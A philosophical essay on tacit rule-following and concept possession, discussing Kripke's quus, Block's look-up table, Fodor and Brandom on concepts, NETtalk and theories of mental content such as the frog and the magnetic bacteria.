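| Damage | With the wire from 3 cut, 3 gives nothing and 4 still gives 11 | With the peg knocked back to six, 3 gives 9 and 4 gives 10 |
| Retraining, so that 3 gives 11 | 4 still gives 11 | 4 now gives 12 |

The machines also differ in how a builder would get them to work. Connecting three wires produces three correct answers, but adjusting the peg until one answer is right makes the other nine right too. On Davies's account, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single internal state causally explains all the cases the rule covers. The machine with the peg meets this condition for "add seven", but the wired machine doesn't, because each of its ten answers has its own cause.

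The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) sets out Evans and Davies's example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker might have learned all 100 sentences separately, while another might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them. Both understand every sentence, but if the second speaker forgets one name, she stops understanding ten sentences at once, whereas the first could forget one sentence about John and keep the other nine. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes the consequence for linguistics that a good theory of meaning has to reflect the causal structure of the states behind speakers' dispositions. This is an answer to Quine because it connects implicit guidance to observable evidence, although that evidence has to include more than the speaker's verdicts.

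However, patterns of damage can mislead. Davies imagines a speaker who has memorised all 100 sentences and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of cells, with nutrients supplied along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all ten sentences that contain a certain name, just as if she had forgotten the name, even though she only had a list of sentences. Davies argues that this happens because the supply isn't sensitive to the information in the cells, so he adds a test of revision. If she learns that she misunderstood one sentence about John, her understanding of the other nine stays the same, whereas a speaker who revises her entry for the name "John" changes her understanding of all ten.

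According to the blog post, somebody could probably devise a similar trick for revision, but it is hard to see how. Suppose a rail joins the ten wires, so that moving one wire to the next lamp moves them all. Retraining the answer to 3 then changes every answer, as it does with the peg. But the position of the rail now determines how much the machine adds, so it seems right to count the rail as a common cause. A shared power line is different because no adjustment to it would turn a machine that adds seven into one that adds eight.

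A further question is whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. A rat that got sick from a certain food will avoid it, and we might say that it believes the food is poisonous. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* quotes Wright's version of Evans's reply. A person who believes that something is poisonous can avoid it, keep it away from her family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or give it to an enemy, while the rat can only avoid it. Evans thought that tacit knowledge of grammar resembles the rat's state, because it serves only speaking and understanding and doesn't combine with the speaker's other beliefs to produce new ones. He also held that the speaker needn't have the concepts that a linguist uses to describe it. The post concludes that tacit knowledge isn't any form of knowledge. That may be right, but Evans's main point still stands, because there can be a fact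 about which of two equivalent rules organises someone's behaviour, though this falls well short of understanding the rule.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a doubt about whether there are facts of this kind even for a person who can state her rule. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which works like this:

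- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5, in all other cases.

If so, the answer that agrees with what you meant is 5. All your past sums fit both functions, just as the quarry's record fits both "red" and "round". Saying that you were following instructions, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, doesn't settle which function you meant. The sceptic can ask whether by "count" you meant count or *quount*, which agrees with counting except when one of the heaps contains 57 or more, and citing another rule to answer this starts the regress.

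The obvious reply is that you meant plus because you were already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke has three objections. Your dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. You are also disposed to make mistakes, and if your dispositions determined what you meant, those mistakes would count as correct answers. His deepest objection is that a disposition determines what you *will* answer, while meaning plus is supposed to determine what you *should* answer.

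Evans and Davies can improve on the reply by looking at the mechanism that produces the answers. To add 68 and 57 by the method taught at school, you add 8 and 7 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 6, 5 and 1 to get 12, which gives 125. The same steps produce all your other sums. Nothing in them checks whether a number has reached 57, and you couldn't compute quus without such a check. So following plus differs physically from following quus, even in someone who has only ever added small numbers.

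This deals with quus, but not with every rival to plus. Suppose a calculator holds eight digits and shows an error when a sum is longer. Its mechanism fits plus only up to 99,999,999. We say that it adds and runs out of room, but its circuits are equally consistent with its perfectly computing a function that stops there. One possible answer is that more columns built like the existing ones would extend the calculator to longer sums, and that these would be sums in plus. Kripke objects to this kind of answer for people, because nobody knows what we would do if our brains were much larger. The answer seems more convincing for a calculator, because it is clear what adding a column would involve.

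Mistakes are harder to account for. A boy who never carries gets 115 for 68 + 57. A single internal state explains all his answers, but they follow the wrong rule. If he still means addition by "plus", something other than that state must make it so, perhaps his readiness to accept his teacher's correction or the language he shares with her. Kripke's own solution appeals to a community whose members check their answers against one another's.

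So the mechanism can determine which rule a system goes by without determining which rule it ought to go by. Similarly, the structure of Sober's toy determined what made the balls fall, but not which end of the tube counted as success. To say which property a machine selects by, we only need to know which rule it goes by. We need to know which rule it ought to go by only if we say that the machine has made an error, or that one of its internal states misrepresents a stone.

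### A table with every answer

The sceptic about quus worries that finitely many correct answers leave open which rule is being followed. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) suggests that even correct answers to every possible question wouldn't settle this. Block was criticising the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a typed conversation as sensibly as a person. The number of conversations that fit into an hour is finite, so programmers could in principle write out all the sensible ones and store them in a machine. When a judge types a remark, the machine searches for a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it searches for one that begins with all three lines. It would respond sensibly to anything, including questions that nobody will ever ask. Block thought it about as intelligent as a toaster, since all the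 intelligence it shows belongs to the programmers.

No one could build Block's table. A keyboard of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 characters, a number with 148 digits, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Tables for small tasks are easy to make. A table of all sums of two whole numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries. Anyone with the table can add those numbers correctly without knowing what a sum is, and a misprint in one entry would not affect the others.

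The table passes the tests applied to the quarry machine. It gives the right response to cases that have never come up, and the counterfactuals about its answers are all true. But it fails Davies's test, because no single state explains its answers. The rule for addition explained them only when somebody was filling in the entries. A table of stones would be similar. Suppose it lists every possible stone, with "accept" beside all the red ones. Whoever compiled it used redness to decide which stones to accept, but each verdict now depends only on a match with one line.

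Defenders of behavioural tests can reasonably point to the size of the tables. A table of sums for numbers of up to ten digits needs 10²⁰ entries, whereas the school method still needs only the hundred single-digit sums and a way to carry. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, notes that if a system needs separate machinery for each possible sequence of inputs, the amount of machinery grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. So when a device of ordinary size handles a huge range of new cases, we have good evidence that it isn't a table and that its answers share causes. This isn't evidence of *which* causes they share, because the boy who never carries also has a compact method.

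Neural networks don't fit neatly into either category. A network spreads what it has learned over many connections, so it may be hard to find one state that explains all its outputs for red stones. But Shea points out that the network as a whole doesn't work like a look-up table, because later layers can use the result of an early step repeatedly. If one early step detects red and a hundred later ones rely on it, damaging that step should affect them all. Davies's test may therefore apply better to the parts of a network than to its overall behaviour.

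### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett thought skill without understanding was the normal condition of living things, though Block's table makes it look like a trick. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he called it "competence without comprehension". Termites build ventilated mounds without a plan or an architect. A cuckoo chick has a good reason to push its host's eggs out of the nest, since it then gets more food, but it needn't know the reason. Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales, because they explain the behaviour although nothing in the animal represents them.

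He also gives the example of lifts, whose human operators once learned from a rule book how many passengers to carry and in what order to visit the floors. Engineers then built automatic controllers that did the job as well or better. The controllers' circuits do what the rules require without reading or understanding them, as an operator could.

A critic can say that the understanding has only moved to the engineers, as Block says about his programmers. That is fair for lifts, but not for termites, because they were shaped by natural selection, which presumably understands nothing. Dennett adds an argument based on the same regress as the worker's cards. If we explain a person's comprehension by saying that some part of her comprehends the rules, we have to explain how that part does it, and adding another comprehending part inside it only postpones the problem. The explanation must eventually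 reach parts that do something useful without comprehending anything. Comprehension must therefore consist of competences that lack it, and Dennett expected comprehension to come in degrees.

I think this is convincing as an argument about where comprehension comes from, but it doesn't show that comprehension makes no difference once it exists. In normal service, nobody could tell an elevator operator who knows what her rules are for from an automatic controller. But if a fire breaks out on the fourth floor, the operator will ignore a call from there, while a controller whose designers never thought of fires will carry its passengers into the smoke.

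Dennett ranked creatures by how they acquire their competence. As van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro summarise the scheme in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, Darwinian creatures are born with fixed behaviour, and Skinnerian creatures learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures can try out an action in their heads before risking it, and Gregorian creatures extend their abilities with tools, above all language. The two linguists argue that training a language model is a Darwinian process, in which each adjustment to the network is a small mutation. The comparison is loose, because mutations occur whether or not they will help, while gradient descent calculates which adjustments will reduce the error. But Dennett's point still applies, because neither process has to understand a language to produce something competent in it.

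### When the criterion has to be an input

The important step on this ladder for selection by a criterion is the one to Popperian creatures, which can deal with hypothetical cases. Shea's distinction between two kinds of computational step helps explain what this takes. A step is *content-specific* if it is reliable only because of the particular contents at its input and output. Someone who has learned to go straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" can't use that habit to draw conclusions about parrots. A step is *non-content-specific* if the same procedure works whatever the contents are. The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" works just as well for robins. Shea thinks human concepts are so useful because they take part in both kinds of step.

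He also distinguishes explicit from implicit information. Information is explicit if it is in a physical state that the system computes with, like an entry in a memory, and implicit if it lies only in a disposition to move from one such state to another. A system can use implicit information only by activating the states that the disposition connects.

Suppose a sorter's camera feeds a network that has learned to output "accept" for certain patterns of light. The information that red stones are acceptable is then implicit. When a green round stone arrives for the first time, the network can reject it correctly without representing the criterion anywhere, although it needs an internal state that responds to the stone's colour. More general procedures don't need to represent their rules either. The school method of addition works for numbers that nobody has written down, and a machine can carry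 it out without containing any statement of what addition is.

Even some hypothetical cases require no more than this. If the network can generate an image of a green round stone, or retrieve one from memory, it can process the image as if the stone were on the belt and produce a verdict. Shea describes artificial systems that learn in a similar way, by replaying stored experiences. A person who asks herself whether she would call a horned horse a horse may be doing much the same.

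But other questions about supposed cases can't be answered by running the sorter. Would a change from "red" to "round" have let in more of last week's stones? If a supplier started dyeing worthless stones red, should the quarry still go by colour? To answer these, a system has to combine the criterion with other information, such as last week's records or the reason for wanting red stones. It can't do that if the criterion exists only as a disposition to open a gate. The criterion has to be an explicit input that the system can compare with an alternative or use as a premise. This is my extension of Shea's distinction, not his own claim, but it fits Evans's contrast between the rat and the person who knows about poison.

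The regress doesn't return here, because the system needs to represent only the criterion it is reasoning about. It can draw its conclusions by procedures it doesn't represent, which also answers the Tortoise's challenge to Achilles.

How far neural networks go beyond content-specific steps is an empirical question, as Shea says. In 2021 he cited an analysis of an image classifier in which particular arrangements of edges led to particular shapes, a process that looks content-specific. He also cited evidence that some components of language models do more general work, such as tracking which words in a text refer to the same thing. Neither finding shows whether a network represents its own criterion in a form it could reason about.

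## Does sorting things correctly show that one has the concept?

Anyone who wonders whether the quarry should keep accepting red stones needs a concept of red. Concepts are parts of thoughts, roughly as words are parts of sentences, so the same concept can occur in the thought that this stone is red and in the thought that red stones sell badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes a view on which having a concept is just having certain abilities. The concept of a cat, for example, might be the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw some inferences about cats. Michael Dummett defended this view with an argument much like the one about the foreman's cards. An English speaker who is learning French may understand it by translating it into English, but she can't understand English by translating it into an earlier, mental language, because we would then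 have to explain how she understands the mental language.

If the abilities view is right, a machine that sorts well already has part of what it takes to have the concept. Fodor attacks the view in *Having Concepts*, where he claims that almost every English-speaking philosopher of mind in the twentieth century held some version of it. The version he sets out involves two abilities. The first is sorting, which applies to concepts like RED (he writes concept names in capitals) that people can use just by looking. The second is drawing inferences. Someone with the concept TREE should be ready to infer that an old woman who swallowed a tree swallowed something vegetable. The inferences can also be about what would have been true in other circumstances. If every adult tree is taller than an inch, then the tree she swallowed would have been taller than an inch if it had been an adult.

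### Which inferences, and which dogs?

Fodor's first argument concerns inference. Suppose that having the concept TREE depends on all the inferences a person would draw about trees. Then people with different beliefs about trees have different concepts, and since everyone has a few odd beliefs, no two people share a concept. They couldn't even disagree about trees, because they would be thinking about different things.

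An alternative is that only some inferences matter. A person with the concept BACHELOR might have to infer that bachelors are unmarried, but not that they are untidy. Fodor asks what makes the first inference part of the concept and the second merely a belief about bachelors. Quine had argued that nobody can tell which inferences are which. Fodor thinks this alone wouldn't prove much, since there could be a difference we can't detect. He objects that nobody has explained what the difference would consist in.

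Some philosophers reply that people need only have similar concepts, a view Fodor rejects. But if understanding comes in degrees, as Carnap thought, there may be no exact point at which a person starts to have a concept. For example, someone who doesn't know that trees are plants understands "tree" less well than a gardener does, but may still have the concept to some degree.

The second argument is that sorting abilities don't combine the way concepts do. People who can think about brown things and about cows can also think about brown cows, and the usual explanation is that they build the complex concept out of the simpler ones. Nobody can recognise every dog, since some died long ago and left no trace, so the abilities view can require only that people recognise good examples in good conditions. But those conditions can differ for the simple and complex concepts. Fodor invents a bird called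 the Night-Flying Bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, but the best way to recognise this bird might be by a song it sings after dark. So a person could be good at spotting blue things and night-fliers but hopeless at spotting Night-Flying Bluebirds, although she has no trouble thinking about them.

Christopher Peacocke, whose theory of concepts is one of Fodor's main targets, replied that concepts combine through what they refer to. Suppose a person's ability to recognise blue things settles that her concept of blue refers to them, and likewise for birds and night-fliers. Her complex concept then refers to whatever is blue, a bird and a night-flier, whether or not she could recognise one. This seems to answer the argument. But having a complex concept no longer requires an ability to sort the things that fall under it, so at best the sorting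 requirement holds for simple concepts.

### A very small circle

The argument Fodor presents as less familiar is about circularity and bears most directly on selection. Suppose all dogs bark and nothing else does. A man who has the concept BARKER but not DOG could separate dogs from everything else without a mistake. To find out which concept he is using, we could ask what he would do with a silent dog or a barking seal. Fodor accepts that such counterfactuals help, but says they depend on what the man "has in mind" when he sorts.

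Even if we knew how someone would sort every possible case, we might not know which concept he was using. Suppose that a girl puts all the triangles in one box and all other figures in another. Every possible triangular figure is also trilateral, and vice versa, so her sorting can't show that she has the concept TRIANGLE and not just TRILATERAL. We could also require her to sort the figures *as triangles*, that is, using the concept TRIANGLE. But she can do that only if she already has the concept. The theory would then be that someone has the concept TRIANGLE if she can sort things using the concept TRIANGLE, which Fodor calls a circle "much smaller than a circle ought to be".

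Looking at how she sorts, as one can with a device, gives "sorting by angles" a non-circular meaning, but it doesn't show that she has the concept of an angle. A device that counts corners sorts by angles, and saying so doesn't presuppose that it has any concepts. The filter sorts pebbles by size in the same sense, and it doesn't have the concept of size. If sorting by a property were enough for having a concept of it, far too many things would have concepts.

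A person can also apply one concept by checking for a different property. A teacher marking 200 drawings of triangles might count the sides of each one because she finds sides easier to see than angles. She is still thinking about triangles throughout, and she relies on knowing that a closed figure with three sides has three angles. To find out which concept she is using, we therefore have to know how the checking fits into the rest of her thinking, not just her verdicts and what she looks for in each drawing. In a footnote, Fodor suggests that to have a criterion in mind is to have a representation of it that plays the right kind of causal role in the sorting, though he doesn't insist on this.

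The circularity is therefore a problem for explaining concepts by sorting, but not for the claim that a thing without concepts can select by one property and not another. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor assumes that what a sorter would do in other conditions depends on what it has in mind. That may be true of the man with the dogs, but four years later Fodor accepted that what a filter would do in other conditions could depend on its structure instead.

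### What it takes to understand "and"

Inference seems better than sorting for distinguishing the concepts "triangular" and "trilateral". Someone who thinks a figure is triangular can infer directly that it has angles, but needs some geometry to work out that it has three sides. Peacocke has a test of this kind, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which two concepts are different if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into a potentially informative one. The thought that all triangular figures are triangular is uninformative, but a child might learn something from the thought that they are all trilateral.

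Fodor argues that explaining concepts by inference is circular too, and he chooses the example that should suit his opponents best, the concept expressed by "and". Peacocke holds that to have this concept, a thinker must find three kinds of inference compelling, without needing any further reason for them:

- from "*p* and *q*" to *p*;
- from "*p* and *q*" to *q*;
- from *p* together with *q* to "*p* and *q*".

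To have the concept "and", a thinker must also find inferences with "and" compelling because of their form. Without this condition, people could pass the test for the wrong reasons. Fodor imagines a disease, which he calls conjunctivitis, that causes its victims to accept a statement with "and" in it exactly when they accept both halves. They would draw all the right inferences without understanding them.

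If recognising a premise's "form" means recognising that it joins two claims with "and", the thinker already needs the concept. If "form" means only grammar, it explains too little, because "John swims and Mary swims" has the same grammar as "John swims or Mary swims", and only the first entails that John swims. Fodor concludes that people find the inferences compelling because they know what "and" means, so finding them compelling can't explain how they know it.

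Rey (2004), in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?*, replies that Fodor had helped to invent the solution decades earlier. A functional definition identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. Suppose a computer stores sentences with the mark # between them. Whenever it holds "*p* # *q*", it can write down *p* and *q* separately, and whenever it holds *p* and *q*, it can write down "*p* # *q*". This pattern of use could make # the computer's sign for "and". The circuits respond to the shape of the mark, and the computer doesn't have to understand it first. Achilles similarly needed a way to draw his conclusion without adding the further premise that the Tortoise demanded.

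Fodor could object that the computer merely has conjunctivitis. But the disease seems like a poor substitute for understanding because we imagine it as a reflex, isolated from the victim's other thoughts. If it worked on every pair of his thoughts, and he used the results to plan and argue, it would be hard to say what understanding he lacked.

### Thinking about triangles as such

On Fodor's own view, someone has the concept DOG if she can think about dogs as such, and "that's all there is" to it. Thinking about them only as Granny's favourite animals isn't enough. She doesn't need to know anything in particular about dogs or be able to pick them out. Fodor calls the view Cartesian and stresses that thinking about something is an event and not a skill. His example is Proust's Swann, who can't stop thinking about Odette. On this view, the girl who sorts figures has the concept TRIANGLE if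 she can think about triangles as triangles, however well or badly she sorts.

This doesn't explain much, as critics have noticed. McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, points out that an animal might have something in mind without using concepts. If that counts as thinking about it, Fodor's condition isn't sufficient for having a concept. If it doesn't count, "think about" must mean "think about by using concepts", and the definition is circular. McGinn also objects that Fodor still treats a concept as an ability, although a man with a splitting headache may be unable to think about triangles and still have the concept. This objection seems less serious, since someone can keep an ability while temporarily unable to use it, as a pianist does when her hands are tied.

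Rey argues that Fodor's objections to sorting apply equally to his own theory of content, which explains what a concept is about by the things that reliably cause people to use it. Triangles would be a problem for such a theory, since anything triangular that causes a thought is also trilateral. Rey worries that if Fodor gives up sorting and inference altogether, he will be left with "first-person meaning mysticism", in which each of us somehow knows what we mean. He allows, though, that psychologists could reasonably leave meaning unanalysed for now and continue studying the mind.

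Fodor doesn't claim to have proved his view. At the end of the paper, he asks what is to be done and answers "Search me." His arguments are more convincing as reasons why sorting isn't enough than as support for an alternative.

### The parrot in the quarry

Wilfrid Sellars, who described the bee's dance as pattern-governed behaviour, also thought that reliable responses fall short of concepts. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed the idea, often using the example of a parrot. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, he supposes that a parrot has been trained to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red, in just the circumstances in which a human observer would say so. If the quarry put this parrot next to the conveyor belt, it would do as well as the light sensor or the worker. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has several times introduced his whole approach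 to mind and language by asking how the parrot differs from the person.

They share what Brandom calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond in one way to some things and differently to others. Thermostats and land mines have such dispositions too. The parrot, unlike a land mine, is presumably aware of its surroundings, but Brandom doesn't count this awareness as understanding. He calls it sentience and distinguishes it from sapience, the understanding that observers have when they report what they see.

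According to Brandom, a person who applies a concept in a judgment takes responsibility for drawing its consequences, finding reasons for it and rejecting whatever is incompatible with it. When the worker says that a stone is red, she is committed to its being coloured and to its not being green all over. If she then notices that a red lamp is shining on the belt, she has a reason to take back what she said. She should also be able to say that the stone would still be red if somebody turned off the lights, but not if somebody painted it green. The parrot makes the right noise, but it isn't committed to any consequences and has no claim to take back. It wouldn't be contradicting itself if it squawked "That's green" at the same stone a moment later.

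Like the machine with the red filter, the parrot would still respond correctly to painted stones. It would squawk at a green stone painted red without any idea of what follows from the stone being red.

Fodor and Brandom agree that the parrot might sort perfectly and still lack the concept, and that no amount of further sorting would supply it. But Brandom thinks the worker's grasp of the concept consists in her ability to draw the right inferences between claims. Fodor thinks this is backwards, because nobody can draw an inference from a thought without first understanding it, or understand it without having the concepts in it. He also doubts that a theory inspired by words like "and" will work for words like "tree", which refer to things in the world.

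In a reply that seems to be aimed at Brandom, Fodor and Lepore use an example to argue that the meanings of words settle the meanings of sentences, but not the other way round. Suppose that in some language "John" refers to Mary, "Mary" refers to John, and "loves" means *is loved by*. "John loves Mary" then means that Mary is loved by John, which is true in the same situations as the English sentence. We could discover the swap by listening for "John is asleep", which would now be about Mary, unless the speakers had also changed the meaning of "is asleep" to compensate. Similarly, Fodor and Lepore think there could be minds able to "think of" things but not to "think that" anything is the case.

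It is hard to imagine a creature that can think of red things but can't think that a stone is red, or wonder whether it is. It isn't clear what would make its state a thought of red things instead of a response like the parrot's. Brandom at least says what the parrot is missing, but his account inherits the problem of which inferences matter. A two-year-old may call all the right toys red before she realises that nothing can be red and green all over. She seems to have learned something about red that the parrot hasn't, though perhaps not everything that goes with the concept.

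Brandom and Fodor also disagree about whether having concepts involves norms. For Brandom, commitment and responsibility concern what people *ought* to infer, whereas Fodor regards thinking about something as a matter of fact, like Swann's inability to stop thinking about Odette. If Brandom is right, a complete description of how a system's states cause one another might still leave out whether it has concepts. The same question came up with the adding machine, because the position of its peg determined which rule it went by but not which rule it should have gone by.

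### Can anyone learn a concept?

If concepts aren't abilities to sort, it is harder to explain how people acquire them. Suppose a new worker has to find out by trial and error which stones the quarry accepts. She guesses that it accepts the round ones, but the foreman shakes his head when she keeps a round green stone. She then guesses that it accepts the red ones, and from then on he nods. She has learned which stones to keep, but she can't have learned the concept RED this way, because she needed it to make her second guess.

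Fodor held from the 1970s onwards that all concept learning would have to work by forming and testing hypotheses. In *LOT 2*, he argues that learning the concept GREEN would require representing the condition under which it applies, as in "It's the green things that GREEN applies to", which already takes the concept. In *Having Concepts*, he makes the same point about "and". We can explain the word by a rule that the inference to "*p* and *q*" is valid if and only if *p* and *q* are both true, but the rule uses "and", so it can't teach the concept to someone who lacks it. A quotation in the blog post *nativism rationalism and empiricism* (2014) states his conclusion more generally: theories of learning explain how experience fixes people's beliefs, not how people acquire the concepts those beliefs require.

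New concepts might be built out of old ones, as BACHELOR might be built out of UNMARRIED and MAN. But philosophers have found very few definitions that work. The best-known attempt defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963. Fodor therefore concluded that most of the concepts we have single words for are innate. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) says this would include virtually all of the more than 500,000 concepts with simple words in the Oxford English Dictionary. Carey replies that learning can create new basic concepts that can't be defined in terms of earlier ones. In *LOT 2*, Fodor went further and claimed that people can't learn even complex concepts. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) disputes this.

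It seems incredible that babies are born with the concept of a carburettor. The usual reply is that people can learn concepts without testing hypotheses. A child who meets an unfamiliar animal might notice its appearance, connect that to a new mental symbol, and assume that other animals with the same hidden nature are the same kind of animal. The appearance helps her recognise the animal but doesn't define the concept.

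Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, accepts this reply but thinks it doesn't go deep enough, because the child still starts from things she can already represent. He argues that new representations can also develop from states that don't represent anything. His main example is NETtalk, a neural network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn written English into instructions for pronouncing it. The network had a hidden layer of units between its input and its output. Before training, the activity of these units correlated with various features of the text but formed no relevant groups. Training adjusted the connections to make the pronunciation more accurate, and as it did, the activity in the hidden layer separated into two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants.

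Nothing in the network had to represent the hypothesis that certain letters were vowels. The training procedure needed an error signal and a way of changing the connections, and it could use both without the network having any state that stood for vowels. Fodor's puzzle arises only if the learner has to *represent* what it is testing, so we can naturally call each setting of the connections a hypothesis that training tested without bringing the puzzle back.

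Fodor had a general argument that such networks offer nothing new. Their supporters say that a network's representations are distributed, or spread over many units. Fodor replied that if they are spread over neurons, this is only a claim about hardware. If they are spread over simpler representations, the network is just building new concepts out of old ones, as in the theory that failed. Shea answers that the units can matter to the explanation without individually representing anything. In one colour-sorting network, the programmers measured the light reflected at 12 wavelengths and wrote each measurement as an eight-digit binary number, which took 96 input units. Each unit holds one digit, and it is hard to see what that digit could represent without the other seven. Yet training works on units like these, adjusting one connection at a time.

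Shea gives a similar account of how babies learn faces. Half an hour after birth, babies already prefer to look at moving patterns arranged roughly like a face. On a theory by Morton and Johnson, this preference is innate and gives a second system in the brain the examples it needs to tell faces apart. Eventually the baby can recognise a particular person, such as John. Shea calls this learning because it depends on information the baby gets from seeing John. If a bump on the head happened to leave the baby able to recognise him, that would not be learning.

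By 2008, Fodor had accepted that some of these processes don't involve testing hypotheses, and wrote that we "jump" automatically from a stereotype to a concept. But he maintained that innate constraints determine which concept we reach. Shea thinks this still treats far too much as innate, and the case of John supports him, since evolution can't have prepared a baby for one particular man.

NETtalk's state for vowels is not a concept by Brandom's standard or by Fodor's. The network can't infer from the fact that a letter is a vowel that it isn't a consonant, and there is no reason to suppose it thinks about vowels as such. Shea distinguishes concepts, which are parts of thoughts, from simpler representations that have no parts. But he points out that Fodor's argument, if it worked, would apply to both. So NETtalk is a counterexample even if it has no concepts, provided its hidden state represents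 vowels and not just the letter patterns that usually spell them.

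## What makes an internal state stand for one property rather than another?

We need a theory of content to decide whether NETtalk's hidden state stood for vowels or only for letters. A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is right or wrong. Philosophers have tested theories of content mostly on the example of a frog.

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. Nearly all of them are flies, which the frog lives on. If someone flicks a lead pellet past, the frog snaps at that too. Suppose the same state in its visual system becomes active just before each snap. The state might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that there is something small, dark and moving.

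### When every cause is a correct one

The simplest theory is that a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with this theory using the case of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her belief means whatever causes it, it means "cat or small fox" and is therefore true. Any other mistaken belief would also be true, because its cause would be part of its meaning. Fodor discusses this as the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it).

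Each proposal about the frog counts different responses as mistakes. In the table, the beetle is small, dark and edible. Healthy frogs don't try to catch an experimenter's hand, but frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may.

| If the state means | Fly | Beetle | Pellet | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| food | right | right | wrong | wrong |
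| something small, dark and moving | right | right | right | wrong |
| whatever causes the state | right | right | right | right |

On the last row the frog can't be wrong about anything, and a state that can't be wrong isn't a representation.

Fodor argues that evolution doesn't settle the matter, even though frogs have this reflex because it fed their ancestors. Where the small dark things are flies, a frog that aims at small dark things eats as well as a frog that aims at flies. He extended this argument to natural selection as a whole. Sober answers that there is selection for whichever property makes the causal difference. That helps less here than it did with hearts, because the prey's darkness affected whether an ancestral frog snapped, while its nutritional value affected whether the frog survived.

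The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which a change in antelopes' haemoglobin let them take up more oxygen. This allowed them to graze on higher ground, so they ate better and had more young. Each effect depended on the one before, and there was selection for all of them. A theory of content has to say which effect in such a chain an internal state is about.

### Bacteria with magnets

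Fred Dretske started from indication, the relation between a compass and the North Pole. A state indicates a condition if the condition obtains and, given the state and certain background conditions, the condition's probability is exactly one. This certainty rests on laws of nature, so a state can sometimes indicate one property without indicating another that occurs with it. But indication can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs when no fly is present doesn't indicate a fly. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge with a stuck needle still has the function of indicating fuel.

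He then found a problem with the remedy. Some ocean bacteria can't survive in water rich in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which steers them down into the sediment, where there is little oxygen. Anyone who holds a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. This is a natural case of misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen is low. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly.

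The bacteria can detect low oxygen only by detecting magnetic north, so any selection for indicating low oxygen was also selection for indicating magnetic north. A second detector wouldn't settle what the state stands for. If the bacteria could also sense light, the state might mean "magnetic north or dim light".

In 1986 Dretske concluded that a creature has states with a definite content only if it can learn any number of new signs of the same thing. Suppose a dog learns that dinner is coming from the rattle of its bowl, then from the sound of the fridge, then from its owner's footsteps at six o'clock. Through learning, each sign comes to control the dog's behaviour because it indicates dinner. The dog's state can't be about a fixed list of sounds, since the list keeps growing. But at any moment the dog has learned only a finite number of signs, and philosophers disagree about whether its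 capacity to learn more is enough to show that its state isn't about the list of those signs.

A frog whose detector is innate and works in only one way would have no state that definitely means "fly", so it wouldn't be making a mistake about the pellet. That is hard to accept as a general result, because much perception is innate and we usually assume that innate perception can go wrong. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a condition for content in general, though he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

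The demand for certainty is also a problem. If 95 of every 100 small dark things at a pond are flies, the probability of a fly, given the frog's state, is only 0.95, so the state indicates small dark things but not flies. Dretske could reply that pellets are absent under the right background conditions. But then the choice of background conditions determines what the state indicates, and the theory needs a reason for choosing these conditions over others.

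### Pellets that depend on flies

Fodor wanted a theory that needed neither learning nor evolution. He published it in 1987 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, refined it in 1990. His idea is that mistaken uses of a state depend on correct uses, while correct uses don't depend on mistakes. For the frog's state to mean "fly", two counterfactuals have to be true:

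- If flies didn't cause the state, pellets wouldn't cause it either.
- If pellets didn't cause the state, flies still would.

Fodor calls this relation asymmetric dependence. He treats "flies cause the state" as a law that can have exceptions, like the laws of geology.

Whether the counterfactuals are true depends on how we imagine the changes. If flies stopped causing the state because the frog could no longer see small dark things, pellets would stop too. But if flies stopped causing it because they had turned white, pellets would still cause it. The other counterfactual requires a frog that ignores pellets but still snaps at flies, and real frogs can't tell the two apart. The counterfactuals are more plausible for the visible features. If small, dark, moving things didn't cause the state, neither flies nor pellets would, but if flies turned white, the frog would still respond to other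 small, dark, moving things. So the theory seems to imply that the state means "something small, dark and moving", and that a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake.

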